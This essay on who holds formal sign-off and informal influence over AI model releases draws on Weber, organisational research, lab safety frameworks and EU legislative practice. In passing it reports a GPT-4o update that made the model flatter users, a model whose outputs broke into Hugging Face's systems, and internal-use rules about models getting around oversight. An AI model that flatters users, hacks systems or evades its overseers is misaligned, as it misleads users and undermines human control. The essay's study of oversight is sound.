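# Formal sign-off and informal influence over model releases at AI labs

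## Official posts, personal influence and the question of who decides

Before AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, release a new model, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic make this decision partly through official posts and committees, and partly through the personal standing of particular people, such as a researcher whose earlier warnings came true or a product chief whom the chief executive trusts. A safety sign-off is a recorded approval, by a named person or body, that a model is safe enough to release or use. Release authority is the power to decide in practice whether, when and in what form a model is released, regardless of who signs. The person who signs off can also have release authority, but sometimes someone else has it. Some safety staff have been able to stop or delay a release through trust and reputation alone,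 and it is unclear what happens to them once a lab makes formal sign-off compulsory.

In 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6, then the company's latest model, would go to a small group of partners in a limited preview. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reporting for The Information, linked this to the US government's wish to review new models before the public gets them, and to the Trump administration's recent clash with Anthropic. Someone at OpenAI would formally approve any release of GPT-5.6, but the views of government officials with no post there seem to have determined its form.

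The same gap can open between colleagues inside one company, and by late 2026 many of them were worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between what the models can do and how far people can control them was widening dangerously fast. A worried employee can go to the person who signs off on a release or to someone that person listens to. Which route works depends on who holds authority over releases.

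### Weber's account of the office

The standard description of official power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) separates power from authority. Power is the probability that someone can carry out their own will in a social relationship despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority, which is narrower, exists where a definite group of people will probably obey a person's commands and accept, at least to some degree, that person's right to give them. Release authority, despite its name, is closer to what Weber called power, since it covers whatever determines whether a model is released. His mention of resistance is also useful because, when everyone wants a model released, nobody can tell whose view decided. The revealing cases are releases where safety staff object and others in the company want to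 proceed.

In *Bureaucracy*, Weber lists the features of the modern office. Rules fix its duties and powers, including the means of compulsion the official may use. A higher office supervises it, and people who dislike a decision can appeal upward by a set procedure. The official works from written files, applies general rules and has the training to do so. The post is separate from the person who holds it. The official does not own the money, equipment or papers that go with the job, and when one holder leaves, someone else normally takes over the post. Weber explains that subordinates owe obedience to the impersonal order that created the post, and only within the limits it sets.

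Under a safety sign-off of this kind, a rule would specify which models need approval and at what stage. The signatory could refuse on safety grounds but not for other reasons, such as the model's price. Her refusal and reasons would go on file, and a named superior would hear the appeal. If she resigned the day before a launch, the launch would still need a signature.

Weber wrote that in developed public administration, a superior's right to supervise does not, as a rule, include simply taking over the subordinate's work. So a chief executive who supervises a safety officer might hear an appeal against her refusal to approve a release, or appoint her successor. If he can sign in her place whenever she refuses, she has very little of what Weber called competence, meaning a defined sphere in which the decision is hers. Weber also noted that some officials, judges above all, have rights to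 their posts. These rights protect the independence of their work and do not make the post private property. A signatory whom the launch's backers can dismiss has no such protection.

Weber's list supports only limited conclusions. *Weberian Bureaucracy*, a 2021 encyclopedia article, points out that Weber never gave a concise concept of bureaucracy, only a set of features that is arguably neither complete nor coherent. The article calls the result an ideal type, and Weber himself expected real organisations to mix his types. A lab's sign-off is therefore better assessed by how far it has each feature than by whether it counts as an office.

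Weber thought that a trained permanent official would usually prevail, in the long run, over the cabinet minister who nominally commands him, because the official knows the subject and has the files. The chart of offices therefore doesn't show who gets their way. This is encouraging for a safety office that runs its own tests and keeps its own records, but the analogy is limited because Weber's minister is an amateur, whereas the people in a lab who want a launch may well have built the model. Weber also observed that the top of a bureaucracy always contains something not purely bureaucratic, and gave the head of a large company as one example, so a safety office may have every bureaucratic feature on the list and still report to someone who has few of them.

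### Formal and informal hierarchy

*Formal and Informal Hierarchy in Different Types of Organization*, by the organisation scholars Diefenbach and Sillince (2011), defines formal hierarchy as "an official system of unequal person-independent roles and positions", with lines of command running from the top down. This is recognisably the ranking of offices that Weber had described much earlier. Their definition of informal hierarchy, which does not come from Weber, is "person-dependent social relationships of dominance and subordination" that emerge as people deal with one another and become established through repetition.

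They set out to explain why ranking persists in organisations that supposedly have little of it. They argued that networks, representative democratic bodies and "postmodern" organisations are much more hierarchical than their labels suggest, and that the changing relation between official and personal ranking explains why. The argument also applies to any lab that prides itself on open debate, where some people's safety objections may count for more than others' even without a rule about whose count.

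A change of personnel is the clearest way to tell formal from informal hierarchy. A new chair of a review committee inherits the powers of the post but not the influence her predecessor held personally. OpenAI is a rough example. The Next Web recounts that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Both teams had budgets and places on the organization chart, but neither outlasted its leaders, whereas an office in Weber's sense would have. Because the teams did research and gave advice but had no power to approve releases, their fate shows how much the standing of safety work depended on individuals, not how a sign-off office would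 fare.

Informal hierarchy in a lab is best taken broadly, as lasting relations of influence and deference that depend on the particular people involved. "Dominance and subordination" is a strong phrase for what happens when a product manager postpones a launch because a colleague looks worried. Status fits labs better, and Romme emphasizes it in *Ladders of Authority, Status, Responsibility and Ideology*, a 2021 review that draws on 190 publications. Status here means the respect a person has from others, which may come from expertise, experience or seniority. Romme adds that such status arises mainly among people who interact every day and is more fluid than official rank. A researcher may therefore have great influence among those who test a model and almost none with the executives who schedule its launch.

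Two of Weber's types of authority resemble informal hierarchy but differ from it. Under traditional authority, people obey the chief personally, out of loyalty, but custom sanctions the chief's position. Charismatic authority is closer, because followers obey an individual whose exceptional qualities they trust, no rule defines the leader's powers, and the authority depends on continued recognition. Weber thought that such a leader needs to prove these qualities, and that long failure will probably destroy the authority. A safety researcher who keeps predicting trouble that never arrives may lose influence in a similar way. However, traditional and charismatic authority both support commands, and Weber explicitly refused to count mere influence as authority, including influence that comes from skill in discussion. A researcher who talks the chief executive out of a launch has this kind of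 influence, since she gives no order and nobody has a duty to obey her.

### Advice, veto and final decision

"Sign-off" can mean that a safety body has an advisory role, a veto or the final decision over a release. In the weakest arrangement, the advisory role, the lab must ask for the body's opinion but is free to ignore it. With a veto, the body can block a launch by withholding approval, but it cannot make a launch happen. With the final decision, the body decides whether the model is released, and no executive has to agree.

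Weber's historical cases are a good guide to how advisory sign-offs behave. The Roman Senate formally only advised the magistrates, but it came to dominate them, partly through its control of finance and partly because senators and magistrates belonged to the same social class. Its advice was still politely worded to leave the magistrates free to disagree, but it became something like a command. The specialist councils of Prussia under Frederick William I also gave advice, which the king accepted or rejected as he chose. Weber judged that such an arrangement always helps to consolidate the chief's power. The Senate and the Prussian councils had much the same formal standing but differed in money and social ties, so an advisory sign-off depends on informal influence for most of its force.

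Weber's examples of the veto include the Roman tribunes and the workers' and soldiers' councils of the German revolution. For a period after 9 November 1918, the regular administration kept working but needed the councils to countersign its acts, until it got free of the requirement. This is close to what a lab does when it adds a compulsory sign-off to an existing launch process. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a similar case. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that this board committee would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

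A compulsory veto probably adds most to personal standing by making the people who want a launch do the persuading. The launch waits until the veto holder signs, whereas without required approval it goes ahead unless somebody objects loudly enough, and the objector uses up goodwill each time. But the people who want the launch still choose what to submit and when, and after a refusal they can change a detail and resubmit. A body with the final decision has more control over this process, but it also has to weigh commercial and other considerations that safety staff may have neither the knowledge nor the wish to judge.

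A strong veto may also be narrow in scope. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described heavy use of the model inside the company for coding, data generation and other tasks, at a time when it was available to certain customers but not to the general public. Even a firm veto over public release would not have applied to that internal use.

### The power to stop and the power to push through

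Informal influence can work for or against a release. The safety network consists of people who have no official power to block a release but whose safety objections carry weight because of trust, expertise or reputation. They can sometimes stop a release that the rules would allow. The launch side consists of the executives, product staff and partners who want a given release to go ahead, and it can sometimes push through one that the rules or the testers would have held back.

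In April 2025, formal test results conflicted with testers' informal judgement over an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good, as did the A/B tests, which give users different versions and compare the results. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, so the testers had no measurement to support their concern. By its own account, OpenAI considered withholding the update based on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later withdrew the update and concluded that launching it had been the wrong call.

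The testers were heard but overruled. This could have happened without anyone applying personal pressure. Good user data strengthens the case of people who want to launch, while testers who only feel that something is off have little to support their objection, however expert they are. OpenAI then changed the rule, undertaking to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, according to the news summary *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*.

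Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in 2026 looks like the opposite case. Anthropic kept the model from general release. The blog gu-log (2026), discussing the company's 244-page explanation, noted that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the formal rules tying a model's capabilities to safeguards, did not require this. Something other than the written policy decided the matter. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher whom Anthropic pays to find out how hackers could misuse its models, tried Mythos during internal review while at a wedding in Bali and was staggered by it.

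The safety network may have stopped a release, but Anthropic's leaders could withhold their own product for any reason, and they may simply have agreed with the testers. The case would be evidence of informal power to stop a release only if someone with the power to launch had wanted a general release and given way.

Confusing the power to delay a launch with the power to get one approved leads to bad inferences about compulsory sign-off. Suppose staff at a lab report that personal influence matters as much as it did before sign-off became compulsory. That would be reassuring if they mean that a trusted researcher can still get a launch postponed. It would be worrying if they mean that the product chief can still get one approved informally, because the rule was meant to end that.

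### What it would mean for informal safety authority to survive

Suppose a lab has a safety network that can stop some contested releases, and the lab then creates a compulsory sign-off. Three things could happen to the network's authority.

A trusted researcher's influence may pass to an official post. The signatory can then stop a contested release that only the researcher could have stopped before, even if few people admire her. Weber called this the charisma of office. One of his examples was the power to absolve mortal sins, which at first only martyrs and ascetics with personal charisma held, and which later belonged to bishops and priests whatever their personal merits. He added that the change is seldom peaceful, and that conflict between the charisma of the office and the charisma of persons is typical. OpenAI's new rule after the GPT-4o episode is a small step of this kind, since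 the next tester with a similar worry can appeal to a policy. How much the rule changes will depend on what happens the next time those who favor a launch want to proceed despite such a worry.

Authority may instead remain with people who have no formal part in the sign-off. They can still get a release stopped, either because executives continue to listen to them or because the signatory privately asks their opinion before signing. The file then names only the signatory, even though the decision followed other people's views.

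Alternatively, the network may lose its authority to people outside it. Safety staff could then no longer stop a release that the launch side wants, either by withholding formal sign-off or through informal influence. This would not necessarily make releases less safe, but safety would depend on the caution of whoever decides. With GPT-5.6, the deciding view seems to have come from government, and the result was a narrower release.

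Informal safety authority survives the creation of an official post only if it continues alongside that post. If it becomes part of the post, safety staff keep their authority, but it is no longer informal. Someone concerned only with preventing the release of dangerous models may not care which happens. But the two kinds of authority are lost in different ways. Informal authority can disappear overnight when the person who holds it resigns, while executives can remove formal authority just as quickly by changing the policy.

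The hardest case to classify, and probably a common one, is a lab that gives the new post to its most respected safety researcher. Her refusals may hold because the rules back her or because nobody would dare to overrule her in particular, and there may be no way to tell which as long as she stays. A lab could also have a mixture, in which the postholder takes over routine approvals while the same few people as before settle contested releases in conversation.

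Diefenbach and Sillince also claim that, in general, informal hierarchy grows when formal hierarchy weakens and shrinks when it strengthens. If that holds in AI labs, stricter formal sign-off should reduce informal influence over releases, but it is unclear whether the safety network or the launch side would lose more of that influence.

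## Who signs off a release at the main AI labs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or somebody he designates, decides whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. Staff test the model and a group of senior colleagues advises him, but only the board and its safety committee can block him. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra had shown signs of extreme hacking ability. Axios reported the planned rewrite the same day, 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra's safeguards were good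 enough for release.

### How a model moves through OpenAI

The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under it, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally goes through the process. Small updates normally don't, unless they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The framework would not have flagged the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because flattery isn't a tracked capability and OpenAI had just moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the framework.

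Suppose a new OpenAI model is good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with levels that OpenAI chose in advance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. (OpenAI previously had a Deployment Safety Board, whose first case, according to OpenAI, was GPT-4.) The group may conclude that the model has reached the High threshold, for instance because it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach the far more demanding Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the automated results leave the group unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, such as testing by outside experts.

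A model at the High threshold needs a second report, on safeguards. In it, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend extra safeguards or a narrower form of release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

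The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI is unusually frank that the group's sign-off is advisory. Leadership can decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion.

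Its members have little protection either. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Unlike Weber's judges, members have no right to their posts, so a chief executive who no longer wants an adviser can decline to reappoint her.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees who ask can therefore find out if the chief executive has overruled the group. This probably discourages him from doing so, but only because he cares what colleagues would think of him, which is a form of informal influence.

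It also matters who prepares the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web argued that a named team had previously "owned" the judgement that a model had reached a critical threshold, but under the written rules a separate group makes that judgement and leadership makes the final decision. Reorganising the testers changes neither step. The more serious concern is that the evidence may now come from people inside the teams that ship the products, whoever their manager is.

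The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the framework. The advisory group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects as it would for a release. The framework already contains one exception, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

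### The board committee and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive, Sam Altman, though he was a member until September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

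In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates at two AI policy groups, reviews individually. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's safety and security committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.

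These agreements seem to have changed the basis of the committee's power more than its extent. The board could already reverse a release decision in April 2025, but under a policy that the chief executive could rewrite, whereas he cannot change an agreement with two attorneys general on his own.

According to Not For Private Gain, the committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security". It is therefore unclear whether executives must persuade the committee before every covered release, or whether the committee can only intervene if it notices a problem in time. The chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had delayed models and had sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that at least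 some releases wait for that review. The April 2025 framework contains no such step.

The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Like the minister in Weber's contest with the permanent official, the committee supervises people who have the information it needs.

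Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI's compliance with each commitment. It rated the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, presumed compliant on the contractual approval right, and potentially noncompliant on staff and resources and on the duty to consider only the mission. The raters regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public and worked from public information, so "potentially noncompliant" should be read as a possibility rather than a finding. Their rating on resources, for example, is based on the absence of visible staff, and the agreement that would settle the question is secret.

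The nonprofit and company boards had almost the same members. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's, and the agreements required a second by late October. The OpenAI Foundation then announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He appears to meet that requirement, because he will attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Kolter, who chairs the committee, is the only other member named in the announcement.

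Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed to the standard method of training models on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Few people have more personal standing among safety researchers, so OpenAI staff may well take him objections that they would not take to a banker on the board. He can also judge the evidence without relying on a summary. Both would strengthen the committee, but it would lose some of that strength when he left.

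### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other labs

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gives a safety officer a share in the release decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the policy is well designed and the company follows it. In a late 2025 comparison of labs' policies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, reported that the chief executive and this officer decide together whether to release a model, then take the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release moves forward. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

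The officer can veto a release if both the officer and the chief executive must approve it, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can overrule the officer. The comparison doesn't show which arrangement applies, or whether the board and the Trust can refuse a release or only review it. Employees have a formal channel for anonymously reporting breaches of the policy to the officer or the board.

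This arrangement comes from version 2.2 of the policy, dated May 2025, under which the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the rules and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, so version 2.2 is better evidence of how the company designed its sign-off than of who signs off today. The decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview went beyond the written rules, so even a full account of the policy would not explain it.

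METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that safety policies share, but at the other labs it can be hard to find out who has the power to decide. Google DeepMind has several councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Approving that plan is not quite the same as approving a launch. The policy introduces the councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so a safety researcher there could not tell from the text which council she has to convince. The Future of Life Institute took this description from version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although version 3.0 had appeared in September 2025.

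At Meta, research and product teams review the assessment of a model's remaining risk, joined by a multidisciplinary group when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or halts it. Meta doesn't identify this team, and the product teams that review the assessment may include people who want the model released. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

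xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular risks but doesn't define how it reaches a decision to deploy. It argues that the expected benefits of a model may outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified, so a bad test result need not stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at all from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The table covers the five labs whose published policies the institute compared. Details for OpenAI come from its own framework and the restructuring agreements. A dash means the comparison gives no rule.

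| Lab and policy | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Internal deployment | Exceptions and rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework and October 2025 agreements | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Yes, for major new agents, large-scale use of models with High cyber capability, and Critical models during development | Leadership, on the group's advice; may relax safeguards after a rival's less protected release |
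| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | No separate adviser; the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust review it; power to reverse unclear | — | Board approves changes after consulting the Trust |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025, with governance details from 2.0 | — | Councils approve response plans | — | — | Update at least once a year; approver not named |
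| Meta, version 1.1, July 2025 | Research and product teams, sometimes with a review group | Unidentified leadership team | — | — | — |
| xAI, August 2025 | No recommending body | Not defined | No oversight body | Plans to publish information on internal use | — |

### What the law requires

Nearly everything in the table is company policy, which a lab can rewrite, and statutes add little to it. The exception is the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases, which also rests on an agreement with regulators.

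California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI published a separate document for this purpose in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also summarises how the company follows the European Union's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The framework does not name who must approve a release; it says only that a model "may be approved" and refers readers to OpenAI's older framework for who decides.

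Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the commitments in this document. The law therefore requires a lab to keep its published commitments but lets the lab decide what they are. OpenAI's document does not give its head of safety a veto. If it did, a chief executive who ignored her refusal might be breaking the law. Even if the reference to the older framework gives legal force to the whole procedure there, that would achieve little, because the procedure lets leadership decide without its advisers.

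The critics call the new document a watered-down version of the old one. For example, it doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) had already described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the new one as an application of it to specific legal duties. Both descriptions can be true, because a company has good reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce. For the same reason, a voluntary safety veto may never be included in such a document.

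The legal document has its own procedure for changes. The advisory group, several named officers and executive leadership can propose them, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The document gives neither body an explicit right to refuse a change.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires AI labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require a safety officer to approve a release.

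The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers a company's internal organisation in more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. At least one member of the management body supports and monitors how the risks are managed, a board committee or independent body oversees this, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the process is adequate. The people responsible should have enough staff, money, computing power and information. At OpenAI, the board of the Irish subsidiary does the overseeing for EU purposes.

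A signatory therefore has to say who is responsible, which several labs do not do in their own policies. The code does not give that person a veto. The management member it calls for could warn the chief executive that a model is too dangerous and be overruled, and the company could still have followed the measures on responsibility when it launched the model.

The code's measure on go or no-go decisions covers using a model as well as releasing it, so it could apply to use inside the lab. OpenAI's legal document covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, whereas the older framework applies more broadly. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that external tests for scheming, situational awareness and hacking came before broad internal deployment, while another said that its external safety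 tests finished only afterwards. A sign-off at public release would have come too late to affect the lab's own staff, who used the model first.

The US government has no general power to refuse a release. In 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models for up to 30 days of government testing before full release. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the process as voluntary. Altman was then urging Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for federal approval. The government's wishes still seem to have shaped the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Officials who can only make requests may have more influence over a lab than its own advisory group does.

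## The view that stronger formal review moves the decision into informal channels

On this view, when a lab makes sign-off compulsory, the people who used to decide on releases may go on deciding informally, in a conversation before the review or an argument over whether the model needs review at all, and the signatory records the result. Giving the safety adviser a veto would then improve the lab's records but barely change its releases. Safety staff might even lose influence, because executives who once had to persuade a respected researcher could now tell her that the safety office is handling the matter.

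Diefenbach and Sillince claim that informal hierarchy grows as formal hierarchy weakens and shrinks as it strengthens. Supporters of this view can cite that claim, but it fits their position poorly because it suggests that stronger formal review would reduce informal influence. There are better arguments for the view that don't depend on this claim.

### Hierarchy in five kinds of organization

The claim comes from a comparison of bureaucratic, professional, representative democratic, hybrid (or "postmodern") and network organizations. Bureaucracies are the simplest case. In *The persistence of social dominance in different organisational forms*, Diefenbach and Sillince (2009) had already described them and the factories of Taylor and Ford as hierarchical throughout.

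Everyday examples suggest how personal ranking enters the other four. A hospital has official grades, but a surgeon's reputation also counts among colleagues of the same grade. A cooperative elects its officers, and those who have served for twenty years tend to get their way. A hybrid company puts self-managing teams inside an ordinary chain of command, and a team without an official boss often ends up with an informal one. In a network of firms, nobody can give orders to everyone, but most members may wait to see what the largest one does. From the most formal example to the least, personal ranking seems to matter more as official ranking matters less. The hospital is a partial exception, since it has plenty of both.

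The pattern seems to rest on this kind of conceptual comparison rather than on measurement over time. Diefenbach and Sillince applied their framework to types of organization that their 2009 paper calls "ideal-typical". These are simplified models, like Weber's, so they can't be observed before and after a reform. Scholars also disagree about what the comparison implies. Romme took earlier reviews, apparently including Diefenbach and Sillince's, to suggest that formal and informal hierarchy tend to complement each other.

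Research on actual workplaces makes a single rule look less likely still. *Understanding Hierarchy in Contemporary Work* (Lundholm, Rennstam and Alvesson, 2012) draws on three ethnographic studies of knowledge work, which is closer to a lab's work than factory work is. It finds that the relation between official rank and rank based on knowledge and initiative varied with how far managers were from the work, both socially and in what they knew. It calls the three forms of this relation loose coupling, translation and integration. A chief executive who reads summaries of test results and one who used to run the tests could therefore have quite different relations with the same safety team under the same rules.

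### What the pattern predicts when taken literally

If informal hierarchy shrinks when formal hierarchy strengthens, fewer releases should depend on who has influence with the chief executive once a lab makes sign-off compulsory. The displacement view implies roughly the opposite.

Some evidence supports the literal reading. Bull and Muster (2021), in *Hierarchie im Spannungsfeld konkurrierender Erwartungen*, studied units that had cut formal hierarchy at two large companies, a French toolmaker and a British software firm. In one of the toolmaker's production halls, teams had representatives instead of foremen. The representatives could not give orders, allot shifts or punish anyone, yet in some teams they gradually took over settling disputes, such as who worked which shift. One worker explained that the representatives had to ask nicely, and that people sometimes refused. At the software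 firm, a department had adopted Holacracy, which replaces ordinary departments and bosses with defined roles and structured meetings. Informal hierarchy emerged there too, but much less. Bull and Muster suggest that the meetings gave staff an official way to reach decisions, so they had less need of an unofficial one.

The findings rest on 33 interviews, and both companies were weakening formal hierarchy, whereas a new sign-off strengthens it. Still, the difference between the two firms is suggestive, because informal leaders appeared where the official structure left nobody to settle a dispute. *Alternative leadership and the pitfalls of hierarchy*, a case study of a non-hierarchical organization, suggests the same, since its subtitle refers to formalization that "enables power to be tamed".

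Predicting that stronger formal review will move the decision into informal channels requires several assumptions. The people who wanted releases before the reform must still want them afterward, and must still have something to offer or withhold. The rule must govern only one step in a longer process, and whoever controls the other steps must be able to use them to influence the decision without much risk. These assumptions are all plausible at an AI lab. For example, OpenAI's advisory group considers a model only after other staff have tested it and written a report.

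People can also keep using old channels after the structure that created them is gone. When the software firm's department reorganized, its internal clients kept going to the people they had always dealt with, regardless of the new roles. The department eventually created a "foreign minister" role to deal with top management and gave it to its former head.

The inverse pattern and the displacement view could both hold, because the first is about how much informal hierarchy an organization has and the second is about where one kind of decision is made. A formal sign-off might make personal standing matter less in most of a lab's dealings, because staff know which form to fill in and whom to ask, while two people still decide the few contested releases in private.

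### Bargaining before the official meeting

The European Union has unusually good data on decisions that moved out of official meetings. Since 1993, under the codecision procedure, the European Parliament has shared lawmaking with the Council, which represents the member governments. A proposal can go through up to three readings, but a treaty change that took effect in 1999 let the two bodies agree on a law at the first.

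To settle a law at first reading, the European Parliament and the Council have to agree in advance. Their negotiators meet with the European Commission's in small closed sessions called trilogues, before the Parliament or the Council has taken a public position. Outsiders cannot see the documents. The full Parliament and the Council then endorse the compromise, and if either reopens it, the early agreement fails. Héritier and Reh (2011), in *Codecision and Its Discontents*, reported that the share of laws settled at first reading rose from 17% in 1999–2000 to 80% in 2008–09. First-reading agreement was originally for technical and certain urgent matters, but negotiators came to use it for important and divisive laws as well.

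At a lab, this would look routine. In March, the product team asks the signatory what she would need to see in May to approve the release. They agree on two extra tests and a usage limit, and she signs on the scheduled day. Nobody has broken a rule, and the release may well be safer as a result, but the decision was made before the official review began. The approval record could look the same whether she had won real concessions or given way.

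The Council initially pushed for early agreements, while the Parliament wanted to keep its committees and full sessions as the normal places for debate. Speed is part of the appeal of early agreements. Laws agreed at first reading took 15.4 months on average, against 35.2 months for those that went to a third reading, though easier laws were probably quicker anyway. A launch team with a deadline has a similar reason to prefer the early conversation.

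The European Parliament already had its new role before 1999, and the surge in private bargaining followed the option to close early, so the case doesn't show that a veto alone pushes bargaining into private. Practice seems to have mattered too, since Héritier and Bressanelli (2013), in *The Informal Politics of Legislation*, found that early agreements became more likely the longer the option had existed. They took this as a sign that the negotiators were learning norms of cooperation. If labs behave similarly, the first few releases under a new sign-off will be a poor guide to later ones.

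The Parliament's negotiators gained influence because they were in the room and knew what was going on, while members outside it lost some, so the Parliament as a whole did not simply lose power to the Council. In a lab, the signatory would be in the negotiators' position, and the testers and researchers whose objections once carried weight might hear of the compromise afterwards. The members who lost influence in Brussels pushed back, and the Parliament adopted non-binding guidelines on early agreements in 2004 and a binding code of conduct in 2009, which gave the informal channel rules of its own.

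### Disputes over which models need review

A signatory can refuse only what reaches her. Somebody has to decide that a model is new enough, or capable enough, to need a signature, and under OpenAI's framework small updates normally go out without one. If the launch side can influence that classification, it may not matter much how strict the review is. (Whether people at labs actually do this is a separate question.)

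Criminal courts have the same difficulty. When a legislature limits judges' discretion over sentences, prosecutors can still choose the charge, which largely determines the sentence. Criminologists call this the hydraulic effect, because discretion squeezed out of one stage supposedly reappears at another. Miethe (1987) observed in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* that most researchers assumed the effect and went on to describe it.

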